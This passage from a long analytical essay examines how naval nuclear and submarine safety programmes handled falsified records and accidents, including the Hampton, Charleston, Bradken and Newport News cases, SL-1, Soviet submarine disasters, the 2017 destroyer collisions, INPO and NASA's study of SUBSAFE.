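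Nobody can say when this decline began, because it was gradual. In a 2019 lecture, Sullivan described such declines as part of a cycle (McKnight 2019, *Former COMNAVSEA Sullivan Packs House at Carderock for Lecture on Submarine Safety*). He argued that a disaster makes an organisation strict and strictness brings success, but then the managers who remember the disaster leave, and their successors relax until the next one. The 21 years between *Thresher* and the review would be about enough time for this. The annual training on *Thresher* is meant to interrupt the cycle by giving new people some sense of a disaster they did not see.

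Auditing failed as a safeguard because auditors who checked only individual submarines could approve each set of papers while the yards that produced them became less careful, so the Navy added functional audits. The review is the best evidence that SUBSAFE can correct itself, because the Navy looked for problems before it lost another submarine. But broken components had alerted the Navy, and it would not have had that warning if the problem had been false records.

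### Reactor logs and examination answers

A reactor crew has to keep the cooling water very pure because the wrong chemistry corrodes the plant. Sailors on *Hampton* were supposed to test the water every day. They skipped the analysis for more than a month and made up entries to hide it, the Associated Press reported in *Nuclear sub crew faked its inspection records* (Deseret News, 2007). Other members of *Hampton*'s squadron noticed during a routine examination, according to The Daily Herald's *Sailors skipped nuclear sub safety checks*.

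The Navy's investigation then found that sailors had been falsifying weekly chemical tests since November 2006, as Fox News' *11 aboard Navy sub disciplined for fraud, cheating* reports. Officers had also faked examination scores or received answers in advance. The Navy disciplined four officers and seven enlisted sailors, and dismissed the captain and the chief engineer. It found no damage to the reactor core.

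Several safeguards failed at once. Supervisors should have noticed that nobody was taking samples and told the captain. Because he did not know, he could not report the lapse in his quarterly letters to the director of Naval Reactors. Rear Admiral Joe Walsh, who commanded the Pacific submarine force, blamed the captain for setting "unachievable standards", not tolerating failure, and berating people in public. Sailors on such a ship have good reason to hide a missed test. The investigators wrote that one officer, whose name the Navy removed, had deliberately kept up "an appearance of ignorance".

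*Hampton* may have been less unusual than the punishments suggest. *USS Hampton Investigation Report Released* (2008), a post on a submariner's blog that quotes the Navy's findings, argues that some of the charges were "piling on". The blogger, a former submarine chief engineer, said it was nearly impossible to give senior people a requalification exam they had not helped to prepare or review, yet the investigators faulted *Hampton* for not doing so. If he was right, most ships could not meet the rule, and crews were routinely breaking it.

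In 2010 the Navy caught sailors on USS *Memphis* who had received exam answers by email and taken tests without a proctor. Former officers told the Associated Press that crews on other submarines took lesser shortcuts, because the nuclear exams had become harder and had little to do with the skills sailors needed. The Navy insisted that the *Memphis* case was a rare lapse, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Navy exam-cheating may fall into 'grey area'*.

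While the Navy was punishing the *Memphis* crew, a larger group was cheating at a Navy reactor school in Charleston, South Carolina, where sailors learn to run a reactor on old submarines moored at a pier. The experienced enlisted instructors there had to pass a written exam to supervise the watch that runs the plant. Brian Bradley (2014), in *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation*, reports that a file of past papers and answer keys left the Navy's control between 2004 and 2006. It circulated for at least seven years, and the exam hardly changed in that time. The exam had five versions, but Courthouse News reports that some staff knew which one was coming and told others.

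One of the instructors reported the scheme in February 2014. He had hesitated because he thought many people were involved. He changed his mind after reading about Air Force officers who had cheated on nuclear weapons exams, which made him more afraid of being caught. Investigators proved that 32 people on the training ship had known about the cheating, and seven said they had kept quiet for fear of the consequences.

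Investigators held more than 950 interviews and implicated 78 sailors. The director of Naval Reactors, Admiral John Richardson, expelled 34 of them and suspended the punishment of two whose part was minor. He cleared 32, and criminal investigators took the remaining ten cases. Naval Reactors also tightened its control over the exam papers. Richardson told the Associated Press, in a story that AccessWDUN carried, that the safety of the reactors had never been in question.

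He may have been right, because the instructors had years of experience at sea and the exam was not their only qualification. But the case is awkward for Naval Reactors because the office was responsible for the training at Charleston, whereas in the *Hampton* case it could blame a bad captain. Examinations are one of its main controls on the quality of operators, and for seven years the results of this one did not show what some of the instructors knew.

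The coolant leak on USS *Houston* involved no known dishonesty. In July 2008, while the submarine was in Hawaii for maintenance, water from a valve ran onto a sailor's leg. The Navy worked out that the valve might have been seeping slightly radioactive water since 2006, including during visits to Japan, and announced this in August. It put the total release at less than half a microcurie, about one four-thousandth of the 0.002 curie ceiling on the whole fleet's yearly releases near shore. The leak was harmless and too small for harbour sampling to detect, but the crew had failed to notice it for perhaps two years and found it by luck.

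### Thirty years of false steel tests

Bradken was the Navy's leading supplier of high-yield steel castings for submarines. Its foundry in Tacoma, Washington, made parts that shipbuilders welded into hulls. The Navy required tests of the steel's strength and toughness (its ability to take a blow without cracking). Elaine Thomas, the foundry's director of metallurgy, changed failing results into passing ones. The Justice Department's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020) puts the number of falsified batches at more than 200 over 30 years. By the time Thomas pleaded guilty in 2021, the department had raised the count to more than 240, a substantial share of what the foundry had made for the Navy.

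The fraud came to light in May 2017, when a laboratory employee noticed that someone had altered the test cards. Prosecutors found no evidence that the company's managers had known before then. The managers told the Navy about the discrepancies, but then made misleading statements suggesting that fraud was not the cause, which slowed the Navy's efforts to find out which submarines had the bad steel. Bradken paid $10.9 million, changed the foundry's management and agreed to publish an account of its mistakes in a trade magazine. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports that Thomas received 30 months in prison and a $50,000 fine. The judge called it "a crime of pride and ego" by someone who thought she knew better than those who set the standards.

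She may have thought so because of which test she was faking. The Maritime Executive's *Metallurgist sentenced to 2.5 years for faking submarine steel tests* describes it as a test of resistance to cracking in extreme cold. Seawater never gets much colder than −2°C, but metallurgists test steel at far lower temperatures because cold makes it brittle. Steel that stays tough in those tests should have plenty of toughness in reserve for a collision or an explosion. Most submarines never experience either, so a casting that fails the test may serve for decades without trouble, and an engineer who sees that happen can persuade herself that the test is pointless.

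The fraud began around the mid-1980s, when the Navy was setting up its independent safety office and starting to audit organisations. The reformed SUBSAFE programme was therefore in place for the whole of the fraud and did not find it. The audits held every two years are for repair firms, and the purchasing rules for new parts produced only a test certificate for each batch, which Thomas could falsify.

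Auditors usually verify objective quality evidence by comparing documents, which does not help if the person who signed a complete form lied about the measurement. To discover the lie, someone has to repeat the measurement or know the person who lied.

An invented example shows how little remeasurement would have been enough. Thomas falsified about 240 batches in 30 years, or eight a year. Suppose an independent laboratory had retested a random 5 per cent of all batches, and that a retest always exposed a false result. The chance of catching her within five years, after 40 false batches, would have been

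1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Retesting only 1 per cent of batches would still have given about a 91 per cent chance of catching the fraud over the full 30 years. Real retests are less reliable than this assumes, because toughness varies from one piece of a casting to the next and a borderline batch could pass the second time. Even so, a small amount of random retesting by someone outside the foundry would probably have ended the fraud decades earlier, so outsiders did either too little of it or none.

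### Welds at the Newport News shipyard

Newport News Shipbuilding, in Virginia, is the only yard that builds the Navy's aircraft carriers and one of two that build its submarines. Its welding has been investigated more than once. While the defence company Northrop Grumman owned the yard, the Navy kept the first three *Virginia*-class submarines in port because of faulty welds in their pipes, and later checked other submarines and carriers for bad welds. According to Fein, in *Navy Report*, the Navy concluded that bad welds were unlikely to fail and that any that did "would leak but not break", which would give the crew time to act.

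The yard's present owner, HII, disclosed in September 2024 that some of its welders had knowingly skipped a required step. An official told Janes that they had not heated the metal before welding, or not for long enough. Heating lets the joint cool slowly, which makes it less likely to crack later. A joint made without this step can still look sound, so an inspector who sees only the finished weld may well pass it.

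The yard learned about the faulty welds from its own workers. Jennifer Boykin, its president, thanked those who had reported themselves or called the company's hotline. Air Force Times' *Navy identifies three vessels impacted by faulty shipyard weld work* (2024) reports that the Navy identified three affected ships in service and began examining 23 others under construction or in maintenance. The three were the carrier *George Washington* and the submarines *New Jersey* and *Hyman G. Rickover*. Carlos Del Toro, the Secretary of the Navy, told Congress that none of the doubtful welds were on parts that affected safety, according to The Maritime Executive's *At least one carrier and two subs affected by Newport News*. He also sent Navy experts to work in the yard. HII ruled out malice and later blamed fewer than two dozen workers.

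It is unclear how long the welders had been doing this, or whether any of them signed for heating that never happened. If Del Toro was right about the parts involved, the welds were probably outside the SUBSAFE boundary, so the case is little evidence of whether certification works. It still provides some evidence about the workforce, because welders in the same yard also make the joints that SUBSAFE covers.

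### Did the system catch its lapses?

The records do not fully support the defence that the Navy's system caught all of these problems and dealt with them, often harshly.

| Case | Time before discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| *Hampton* chemistry logs | Less than a year | Squadron's routine examination |
| Charleston exam answers | At least 7 years | One instructor reported it |
| Bradken steel tests | About 30 years | A laboratory employee noticed altered cards |
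| Newport News welds, 2024 | Unclear | Welders and other workers reported it |
| *Houston* coolant leak | About 2 years | Water ran onto a sailor |

An official inspection uncovered only one of these five cases, and that deception was the shortest. Five cases are too few to show a trend, and the table includes only discovered deceptions. Any still going on would, if anything, make the inspections' record worse.

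How much credit the programmes deserve depends largely on whether a colleague's tip counts as the system working. It probably should at Newport News, where the yard had a hotline, people used it, and the company told the Navy. The case is much weaker at Charleston, where at least 32 people knew and one of them spoke up, prompted by a scandal in another service. At Bradken it took 30 years for someone to notice the altered cards, and the managers then misled the Navy. The programmes' own training and audits contributed little to the discoveries at Charleston and Bradken.

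Physical safety margins did more to prevent harm. Corrosion is slow, so months of neglected chemistry on *Hampton* did no visible harm. Pipes that leak before they break give the crew a warning. The steel was apparently tougher than ordinary service required, since The Washington Times (2021) reported no evidence that any hull had failed because of the steel. The Navy now has to spend money monitoring the affected submarines more closely.

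Nobody knows how well the weaker steel would withstand a severe blow. The hull of *San Francisco* survived hitting an undersea mountain in 2005, but the submarine had entered service in 1981, before the known fraud began. Its survival is therefore good evidence for the design but not for Bradken's later castings.

The falsification cases suggest that signed evidence can be false for years while good engineering prevents an accident. This weakens the argument that the Navy can estimate its risk of a rare disaster by counting small failures. The count is useful when many people record failures independently and gain nothing by hiding them, but much less useful when the person who makes a measurement also signs for it and will suffer if the result is bad.

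The standards may have made lying more tempting. Walsh thought the captain of *Hampton* demanded more than his crew could do, the sailors on *Memphis* faced exams that former officers considered irrelevant, and Thomas apparently had no respect for the test she was faking. Naval Reactors tries to avoid this by writing fewer requirements and making sure people can meet them. That is good advice, but it works only if someone at the top hears that a requirement is unreasonable, and people who fear the consequences tend to fake the result instead of complaining.

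No comparable case of false safety records has become public in 2025 or 2026. In March 2026 four defendants paid $10.5 million to settle claims over welding equipment for submarine work, but ENR's *Defense Suppliers Settle $10.5M False Claims Case* describes a dispute about prices, not quality. The lack of new cases is not very reassuring, because the Charleston instructors cheated for at least seven years before anyone reported them. A deception that began in 2020 could easily still be going on.

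## Defence programmes with worse records

Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE both had ample Cold War funding, crews who had to obey orders, and a mission that an accident would disrupt. If these advantages explain their records, other defence programmes that shared them should also have good safety records. The US Army's reactor in Idaho, the Soviet nuclear submarine fleet and the US Navy's destroyers in Japan shared at least some of them, and all three had fatal accidents.

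These cases were chosen because they involved failures, so they can't show how often defence programmes fail. But one failure is enough to show that a defence setting does not guarantee safety, and the details may show what else a programme needs.

### The Army's reactor in Idaho

In the 1950s the Army was shipping diesel fuel to radar stations across the Arctic and hoped to replace it with small nuclear plants. Argonne National Laboratory designed a prototype, SL-1, that produced 3 megawatts of heat. The AEC put it at a testing station in the Idaho desert, where Rickover's office also had a prototype submarine reactor. From February 1959 the company Combustion Engineering ran SL-1 for the AEC, with crews from the Army, Navy and Air Force who were training to run such plants.

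Five control rods kept the reactor shut down. Pulling out the central one would make the reactor "critical", meaning that the chain reaction would sustain itself, even with the other four fully inserted. According to *SL-1 Accident* (1961), the report of the Atomic Energy Commission's board of investigation, this had been true since the reactor first started.

The safety margin then shrank. The designers relied on boron, which absorbs neutrons, to offset the extra uranium in a new core. They had meant to mix it into the fuel, but to get the fuel sooner they had it welded on in thin strips. The strips bowed between the welds and broke up. In August 1960 inspectors found large pieces missing, and the company roughly estimated that 18 per cent of the boron was gone. Removing fuel for inspection knocked more off, so a formal review recommended ending the inspections and continuing to run the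 reactor. In November the company added strips of cadmium, another absorber, and began running the reactor at higher power. By December, lifting the central rod about 17 inches would have made the cold reactor critical.

The rods were also sticking. When the crew shut the reactor down on 23 December, they released all five to fall into the core. Two fell cleanly, one moved half an inch and stuck, and two did not move at all, so the crew drove those three in with motors. Operators had been recording the sticking for months, and their supervisors had told them to run the rods up and down on every shift to keep them free. Yet the company's project manager and an assistant director of its nuclear division told the board they had not known of any significant difficulty. AEC headquarters knew about the boron but apparently not about the rods.

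On the evening of 3 January 1961 three men were reconnecting the control rods to their motors. Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor* (2024) explains that the job required them to lift each rod about three inches by hand. The training procedure set a four-inch limit but did not give the reason. At 9.01 the central rod came out much too far and too fast. In four milliseconds the core released enough heat to turn the water around the fuel to steam, which drove the water above it into the lid. The reactor vessel rose nine feet and hit the ceiling. All three men died in what was the first fatal accident at an American power reactor.

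Scratch marks on the rod showed that it had come out far enough to cause an explosion. The laboratory's history gives the distance as 26¼ inches, while the abstract of the clean-up contractor's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation, May 1961 Thru July 1962* gives 20 inches as the position at which the rod jammed.

Nobody knows why the rod moved. The board thought it might have stuck and then come free while someone was pulling hard on it. It calculated that after the reactor became critical, the rod had to travel only another 6 to 8 inches, which at about 24 inches a second takes at most a third of a second. Engineers later built a mock-up with a rod of the same weight, and most of the men who tried it could lift it with little difficulty. They also asked other military operators whether they had known that pulling the rod would make the reactor critical. The operators said they had, and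 that they had talked about doing it if the Russians ever reached their radar station. The board found no evidence of sabotage. Whether the rod jammed or someone pulled it out deliberately, the design let one person destroy the reactor with a single pull.

### Who was responsible for SL-1

The board thought a prudent operator would have stopped running SL-1 until someone had analysed its known defects. It could not single out one person or group as responsible, because so many shared the responsibility. The Defense Department had asked for the reactor, and the armed services supplied the crews, but the department was not responsible for the reactor. The company's project manager spent half his time in Connecticut. At night the crews worked without a company supervisor, because the AEC's Idaho office and the Army's reactor officials wanted to learn whether military personnel could run the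 plant alone, as they would in the Arctic. In November 1960 the company asked the AEC to confirm this arrangement in writing, but it had received no answer when the reactor exploded.

The plant received little independent safety review. The AEC's safety reviewers and its advisory committee had approved the design in 1958, but nobody asked them to review it again when the boron fell off. The company's own nuclear safety committee had last reviewed the plant in February 1959. Staff from the Idaho office visited often, but their safety appraisals did not cover the nuclear side of the operation.

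The Army had a version of Rickover's double appointment. The AEC's Army Reactors office, which was in the same AEC division as Naval Reactors, also answered to the Army's Chief of Engineers for crew training and research. But its head testified that he could only plan, observe, advise and recommend, and had no authority over the Idaho office. Rickover could give his contractors orders, and the engineers he posted to their plants told him whether the contractors obeyed.

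The two programmes had the same parent agency, the same testing station and similar technology, but very different results. The comparison is imperfect, because submarines mattered more to the country than Arctic radar stations, and Rickover had much more money and many more engineers. Still, Army Reactors could have taken SL-1 out of service without a large budget if it had known about the rods and had the power to act. After the accident, an AEC commissioner told Congress that no future design would let a reactor become critical through the movement of a single rod, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

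### Soviet submarines

Soviet nuclear submarines had a much worse record than American ones, although the size of the difference is uncertain. Ølgaard (1996), in *Accidents in Nuclear Ships*, examined 61 reported events for a Nordic safety programme and discarded those that did not seem credible. That left 35 Soviet or Russian events, five American and one French. He warned that more information had come out about Soviet accidents than Western ones, so his list might omit some Western cases. As far as he knew, though, no Western nuclear ship had lost its reactor coolant or had an uncontrolled chain reaction, while the Soviet navy had several accidents of both kinds.

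The submarine K-19 lost coolant on 4 July 1961, six months after SL-1 exploded. A pipe connected to one of its two reactors cracked during an exercise in the Atlantic. The probable cause was an earlier pressure test in which the gauges failed and the pressure reached about 400 atmospheres in a system designed for 200. The captain in charge of the test did not report the excess pressure, so nobody repaired the system.

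The reactor shut itself down, but decay heat kept heating the fuel. According to some of Ølgaard's sources, K-19 had no emergency cooling system because installing one would have delayed her completion; according to another, she had one and it failed. The crew built a cooling system from the drinking-water supply and pipes taken from other equipment. Teams of three welded it in the reactor compartment for five to ten minutes at a time, wearing raincoats and gas masks. The system worked, but eight men died of radiation sickness. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear-Powered Ships*, an industry account, gives the same death toll. The navy fitted a new reactor compartment and sent K-19 back to sea.

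K-429 shows the schedule pressure a captain could face. In June 1983 she left port in the Pacific with 120 people on board instead of the regulation 87, and an admiral ordered her straight to a firing range where the water was about 2,000 metres deep. *From Ukraine peace plans to Kazakh uranium*, by the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, reports that Captain Suvorov refused because he did not know the assembled crew well enough, and insisted on a test dive in shallow water first.

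K-429 flooded during that test dive because her ventilation openings had not been closed. She was also about 60 tonnes too heavy, because the men responsible for checking her weight had not done so. Someone then turned the wrong handle and released compressed air into the sea instead of the ballast tanks. By Bellona's account, fourteen men died in the flooded compartment. Most of the crew escaped from the seabed because the water was shallow. If Suvorov had obeyed, everyone on board would probably have died. He had the authority to delay the mission but had to defy an admiral to use it, and a court later sent him to prison over the sinking.

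The accident at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, was similar to the one in Idaho. On 10 August 1985 workers had just refuelled the submarine K-431 and found that the lid of one reactor was not sealed properly. They lifted it again without detaching the control rods, which rose with it. This started a chain reaction, causing a steam explosion that threw a fuel element 70 to 80 metres and killed ten people. Another 290 received significant doses of radiation.

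The Soviet navy had already had almost the same accident in February 1965, when workers refuelling K-11 raised a reactor lid too high with the control rods attached and the reactor became critical. Nobody had marked the height limit correctly, and the neutron detectors were off. By 1985 the regulations required workers to detach the rods first, probably because somebody had learned from K-11 or worked out the danger independently. The workers at Chazhma Bay broke the rule and nobody stopped them. A second signature before the crane moved, like the one SUBSAFE's re-entry control requires, would have been a simple way to prevent the explosion.

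The Russian submarine *Kursk* sank in August 2000. She was a Soviet design, and the Russian fleet had kept many Soviet habits. A practice torpedo exploded, and about two minutes later other torpedoes detonated. All 118 people on board died. State investigators concluded in 2002 that hydrogen peroxide had leaked from the practice torpedo, which used it for propulsion. The British navy had abandoned torpedoes that used hydrogen peroxide after one exploded and sank HMS *Sidon* in 1955.

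Senior Russian officers first blamed a collision with a foreign submarine, and the navy was slow to accept foreign help. Norwegian divers opened the escape hatch nine days after the sinking. Earlier help might not have saved anyone, since the 23 men who survived the explosions probably died within hours. But the reaction fits the neglect argument well, because the officers blamed an adversary for an accident and treated possible rescuers as a security problem.

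Secrecy lasted even longer. Western governments had only raw intelligence about K-19 until Soviet sources confirmed the accident in 1990. According to Bellona (2003), the Russian navy's commander-in-chief was still denying submarine accidents in 2003. The same article describes Grigory Pasko, a naval journalist whom the security service arrested for treason in 1997 after he gave Japanese television a film of Russian ships dumping nuclear waste at sea. A court acquitted him of treason but convicted him of abusing his official authority.

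The US and Soviet navies both kept secrets from the public, so the important difference is probably how each handled reports of faults internally. Naval Reactors circulates such reports, whereas a Soviet captain who reported an over-pressure test would mainly have incriminated himself.

The armed forces were not responsible for all of this. The worst reactor accident in history, at Chernobyl in 1986, happened at a Soviet civilian power station, so many of the causes probably lay in the Soviet state as a whole. The fleet's record is therefore weak evidence that military bodies neglect accident prevention. It is better evidence that military discipline, high priority and the fear of losing a ship are not enough to prevent accidents.

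### Two collisions in 2017

The US Navy's destroyers are a closer comparison, because the same service operated them in the same years as SUBSAFE submarines. Early on 17 June 2017, USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors drowned in their sleeping quarters. On 21 August, USS *John S. McCain* turned across the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Both ships were based in Japan, and neither had lost engine power or steering.

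*Fitzgerald* should have given way because the other ship was on her right. The officer in charge of the watch broke the captain's standing orders by not calling him as the other ship approached, and the team watching the radar below did not warn the bridge.

The captain of *John S. McCain* saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both course and speed in a busy channel, so he ordered another sailor to take over speed control. While changing the settings on a touch screen, the crew accidentally moved the steering to a different console, and the helmsman thought the steering had failed. The crew then slowed only one propeller, which made the ship swing to the left. Some of the sailors on watch were on loan from a cruiser with different controls. The captain had also put off calling a larger and more experienced team to the bridge, against his officers' advice, because he wanted his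 crew to get more sleep.

The GAO had warned in 2015 that ships based in Japan spent so much time on operations that their schedules had no dedicated training periods. In September 2017 it told Congress that 37 per cent of the warfare certifications held by crews of cruisers and destroyers based there had expired by June, more than five times the share in 2015. It also cited a Navy study in which sailors were on duty an average of 108 hours a week, 28 more than the Navy's standard.

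The Navy shrank from 333 ships in 1998 to 271 in 2015 but still kept about 100 deployed. The share deployed therefore rose from about three in ten to nearly four in ten, which left less time for training and repairs.

An expired certification does not prove that a crew can't steer safely, because the certifications cover everything from seamanship to missile defence. But the GAO gave its first warning before anyone had died, so its evidence does not depend on hindsight. The Navy's own review in October 2017 largely agreed with the GAO. A ship with an expired certification could stay in service if commanders approved a "risk assessment and mitigation plan" listing the steps they would take to compensate. The review found that these waivers had become routine. It also criticised a "can-do" culture in which crews accepted missions they were not ready for.

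Around the start of the same year, the submarine *Boise* lost her certification to dive and stayed in port. The Navy needed submarines as well as destroyers in 2017, but NAVSEA, which does not command submarines at sea, had to approve any exception for *Boise*. In Japan, by contrast, the commanders who had to supply ships for missions also had a large say in whether the ships were ready. After the collisions, the Navy cancelled the existing waivers and set up a separate group in Japan to oversee the training and certification of ships there, an arrangement close to SUBSAFE's separation of powers.

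The people at the top do not explain the difference. Admiral Richardson, who had expelled the Charleston instructors when he was director of Naval Reactors, had been Chief of Naval Operations since 2015. He knew how Naval Reactors worked, but as Chief he did not have a director's control over the training of each destroyer's crew.

Submarine crews have made navigational errors much like those on the destroyers, so submariners are not simply more careful either. *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain in 2005, and *Connecticut* hit another in the South China Sea in October 2021. The Navy concluded that the 2021 accident was preventable and removed the captain. SUBSAFE does not cover navigation. Strict control seems to improve safety in the areas it covers but to do much less for the rest of the ship.

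### Five programmes compared

Separation of powers can't be the whole explanation, because Naval Reactors doesn't have it. In both successful programmes, technically competent people see the evidence and can refuse to go ahead. In the other three, somebody usually knew about the problem but could not stop the work. SL-1's operators recorded the sticking rods, and the GAO published the growing backlog of expired certifications.

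Five programmes are too few to prove that this is the cause, especially since we already know how each one turned out. The pattern does count against the simpler explanations that defence bodies always neglect accidents and that the defence setting itself makes programmes safe.

| Programme | Who could stop work | Who set the standards | Who saw the evidence | What schedule pressure did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
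| Naval Reactors | The director, and his field staff at the shipyards | The director | The director and his engineers, through letters, reports and resident staff | The director has to resist it himself, after hearing his engineers' objections |
| SUBSAFE | The programme manager, the technical authority or the safety office, before certification | The technical authority | All three offices, and auditors from other organisations | *Scorpion* sailed uncertified in 1968, but *Boise* stayed in port |
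| SL-1 | The contractor and the AEC, but no supervisor was present at night | The AEC approved the design; the contractor never finished satisfactory operating procedures | Operators recorded the sticking rods, but senior managers said they did not know | Designers welded on boron strips to get the fuel sooner |
| Soviet submarines | Captains, if they were willing to defy an admiral | The navy and the state's design bureaus | Mostly people inside the navy, who had reason to hide it | K-19 may have sailed without emergency cooling; K-429 sailed with a crew her captain did not know |
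| Destroyers in Japan | Commanders who also needed the ships for missions | The Navy's surface force command | Navy commanders and the GAO | Waivers took the place of expired certifications |

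## Attempts to copy the model in civil nuclear power and at NASA

If the two good programmes had in common that competent people could refuse, that power is what others should copy. Civil nuclear power, NASA and the Energy Department's weapons sites have all tried to copy at least part of the Navy's model. They adopted inspections and expert staff fairly easily, but the power to refuse was much harder to copy, because someone who already had the final say would have had to give it up.

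### Rickover's testimony after Three Mile Island

The civil nuclear industry adopted the Navy's reactor technology long before it adopted any of the Navy's methods. Westinghouse and General Electric ran Rickover's two laboratories, and by the mid-1950s both were working with electricity companies on full-scale commercial plants, according to an article from the Naval Submarine League. Three Mile Island had a pressurised-water reactor, the type that powered *Nautilus*. But the electricity companies did not copy Rickover's control over design, crews and repairs.

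The Three Mile Island accident began on 28 March 1979. Eight weeks later Rickover (1979), in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, told a House subcommittee that he would not judge it because the facts were not all in, lawsuits were likely, and naval and commercial plants differed significantly. A naval reactor must change power quickly and withstand shocks far greater than the earthquakes that civil plants are designed for, and a ship has no grid to supply it if its own reactor stops.

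These differences all make a naval reactor harder to run, but its smaller size makes it easier. The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island produced almost 2,800 megawatts of heat at full power, so its decay heat just after shutdown was about 180 megawatts, more than a 150-megawatt naval reactor produces at full power. A civil operator who copied every naval rule would still have had a much harder cooling problem.

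Rickover spent more of his testimony on why people who wanted to copy him usually failed. An admiral whose conventional ships kept breaking down had once asked him for only his procedure for identifying faulty equipment. Rickover said the admiral was looking for a checklist that would magically solve his problem. Every element of the programme depended on the others, he said, and "you cannot separate out and use the pieces which you like".

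This claim suited Rickover because it protected his programme from anyone who wanted to trim it and let him blame any failed copy on incomplete copying. But he had some evidence for it. For years, senior naval officers had asked him to stop interviewing candidates and set academic standards instead. He refused because he thought some people with excellent grades could not be trusted with a reactor at sea. A company that copied only his syllabus would have ended up with roughly the system his critics wanted.

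Rickover was responsible for research, construction, training and repair, an arrangement that was almost impossible for the civil industry to copy. He told the subcommittee that his programme would not have worked if those responsibilities had been divided among different people. In civil nuclear power, one company usually designed the reactor, another designed the rest of the plant, and a third ran it, while the NRC licensed it. Rickover also had powers over people that few civilian employers have. A sailor who used an illegal drug after joining the Navy could never operate a reactor again, however well he behaved afterwards.

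He did have this control at one civil plant, the Shippingport Atomic Power Station in Pennsylvania, which a local electricity company operated under his office's supervision from 1957. It ran until 1982 without a serious accident. One plant proves little about safety, but it shows that his methods could work outside the Navy when his office stayed in charge.

Training looked like the easiest part of the model to copy. Naval operators spent six months on theory, then learned to run a land-based reactor, including in simulated emergencies, before they joined a ship. The NRC's chairman wrote to Rickover that he had found the section on operator training "most interesting and helpful" (Hendrie, 1979).

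In 1983 the owner of Three Mile Island asked Rickover, who had retired, to assess its nuclear subsidiary before it restarted the plant's undamaged reactor. *Rickover's Assessment of Three Mile Island* (1983) concluded that the company had the competence and integrity to run the reactor safely, and the reactor restarted in 1985. Rickover had evidently come to think that a civilian company could run a reactor safely without an admiral in charge.

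### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), which reported on 30 October, recommended among other things that the industry set its own safety standards and arrange independent evaluations of its plants. The industry was already planning a body to do this, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in Atlanta that December. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of *Nautilus*. His successor, Zack Pate, had also commanded a nuclear submarine, and many of the early staff were veterans of the nuclear Navy.

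Every American company with a nuclear plant joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that these competitors joined because each needed the others to be careful, since an accident at the worst plant could turn the public against all of them.

About every two years, INPO sends a team of roughly 20 people to each plant for two weeks. Some of the team work at other plants, which people from the inspected plant may later inspect, as in SUBSAFE's audits. But INPO's inspectors compare the plant with the best practice they know of, not just with written requirements. Like Naval Reactors, INPO also circulates reports of faults among the plants.

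INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but the companies' chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant is rated badly has to face peers whose businesses it puts at risk. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

INPO cannot shut down a plant, which is the biggest difference between it and Naval Reactors. It had complained for years about the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania, with little effect on the owner, Philadelphia Electric. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the station to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Pate then told the company's directors that its plans for reform were inadequate, and its chairman and president soon left. Rees argues that INPO's influence depends on having the NRC behind it. Peach Bottom supports him,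 because INPO saw the problem first but the company acted only after the NRC had closed the plant.

INPO's secrecy is open to the same objection as the Navy's. A campaign group sued the NRC for copies of INPO's reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. INPO's defenders say that people would stop admitting faults if the reports were public, which is plausible. But the secrecy also prevents people who live near a plant from finding out what the industry's best-informed inspectors think of it.

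Plant performance has improved greatly since 1979. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Each shutdown relies on the safety systems, so having fewer should reduce the chances of an accident. Workers' radiation doses have also fallen steeply. Plants run for far more of the year, and their output rose from about 56 per cent of the maximum possible in 1980 to 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000.

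How much of this is due to INPO is disputed. Every company joined at once, so there was no group of American plants outside INPO to compare with. The government tightened its own rules at the same time. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits the federal side with strict new inspection and safety protocols and new training standards for operators. Plants in Finland and Switzerland, which had no INPO, were already producing more than 80 per cent of their maximum output in the 1980s.

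Economists have found another cause for the later gains. From the late 1990s, some states opened their electricity markets to competition, and about half of the country's reactors passed to companies that earned more when a plant ran more. Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that this change and the accompanying mergers raised output by about 10 per cent. Hausman (2014) compared sold and unsold plants and found that safety improved after the sales. INPO inspected both groups, so it can't explain the difference.

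The timing is stronger evidence that INPO reduced unplanned shutdowns than that it raised output. Shutdowns fell steeply in the 1980s, when INPO was setting targets for reducing them and the market had not yet changed, while output hardly rose between 1980 and 1985. But the NRC introduced new rules during the same years, and nobody has found a convincing way to separate their effect from INPO's.

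INPO's inspections also missed a serious fault. In March 2002 workers repairing a nozzle at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining was holding in the high-pressure water. Both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant for years. The NRC had drafted an order to close it for inspection by the end of 2001, but it hesitated to use its power to refuse a delay when a shutdown would have been expensive, and agreed to wait until mid-February.

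### NASA, before and after *Columbia*

NASA began studying the Navy before it lost *Columbia*. Its administrator, Sean O'Keefe, wrote to the Secretary of the Navy in 2002 to propose the benchmarking exchange. NASA (2002) published its first report that December and suggested that the agency consider copying SUBSAFE's separate organisation for checking compliance. In January 2003 a Navy group visited the Kennedy Space Center, attended a flight readiness review and saw *Columbia* up close.

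*Columbia* took off on 16 January. A piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing, and on 1 February the shuttle came apart as it re-entered the atmosphere. During the flight, engineers asked for military photographs of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request. The engineers could not persuade anyone to get the photographs without proof of damage, which only the photographs could have provided.

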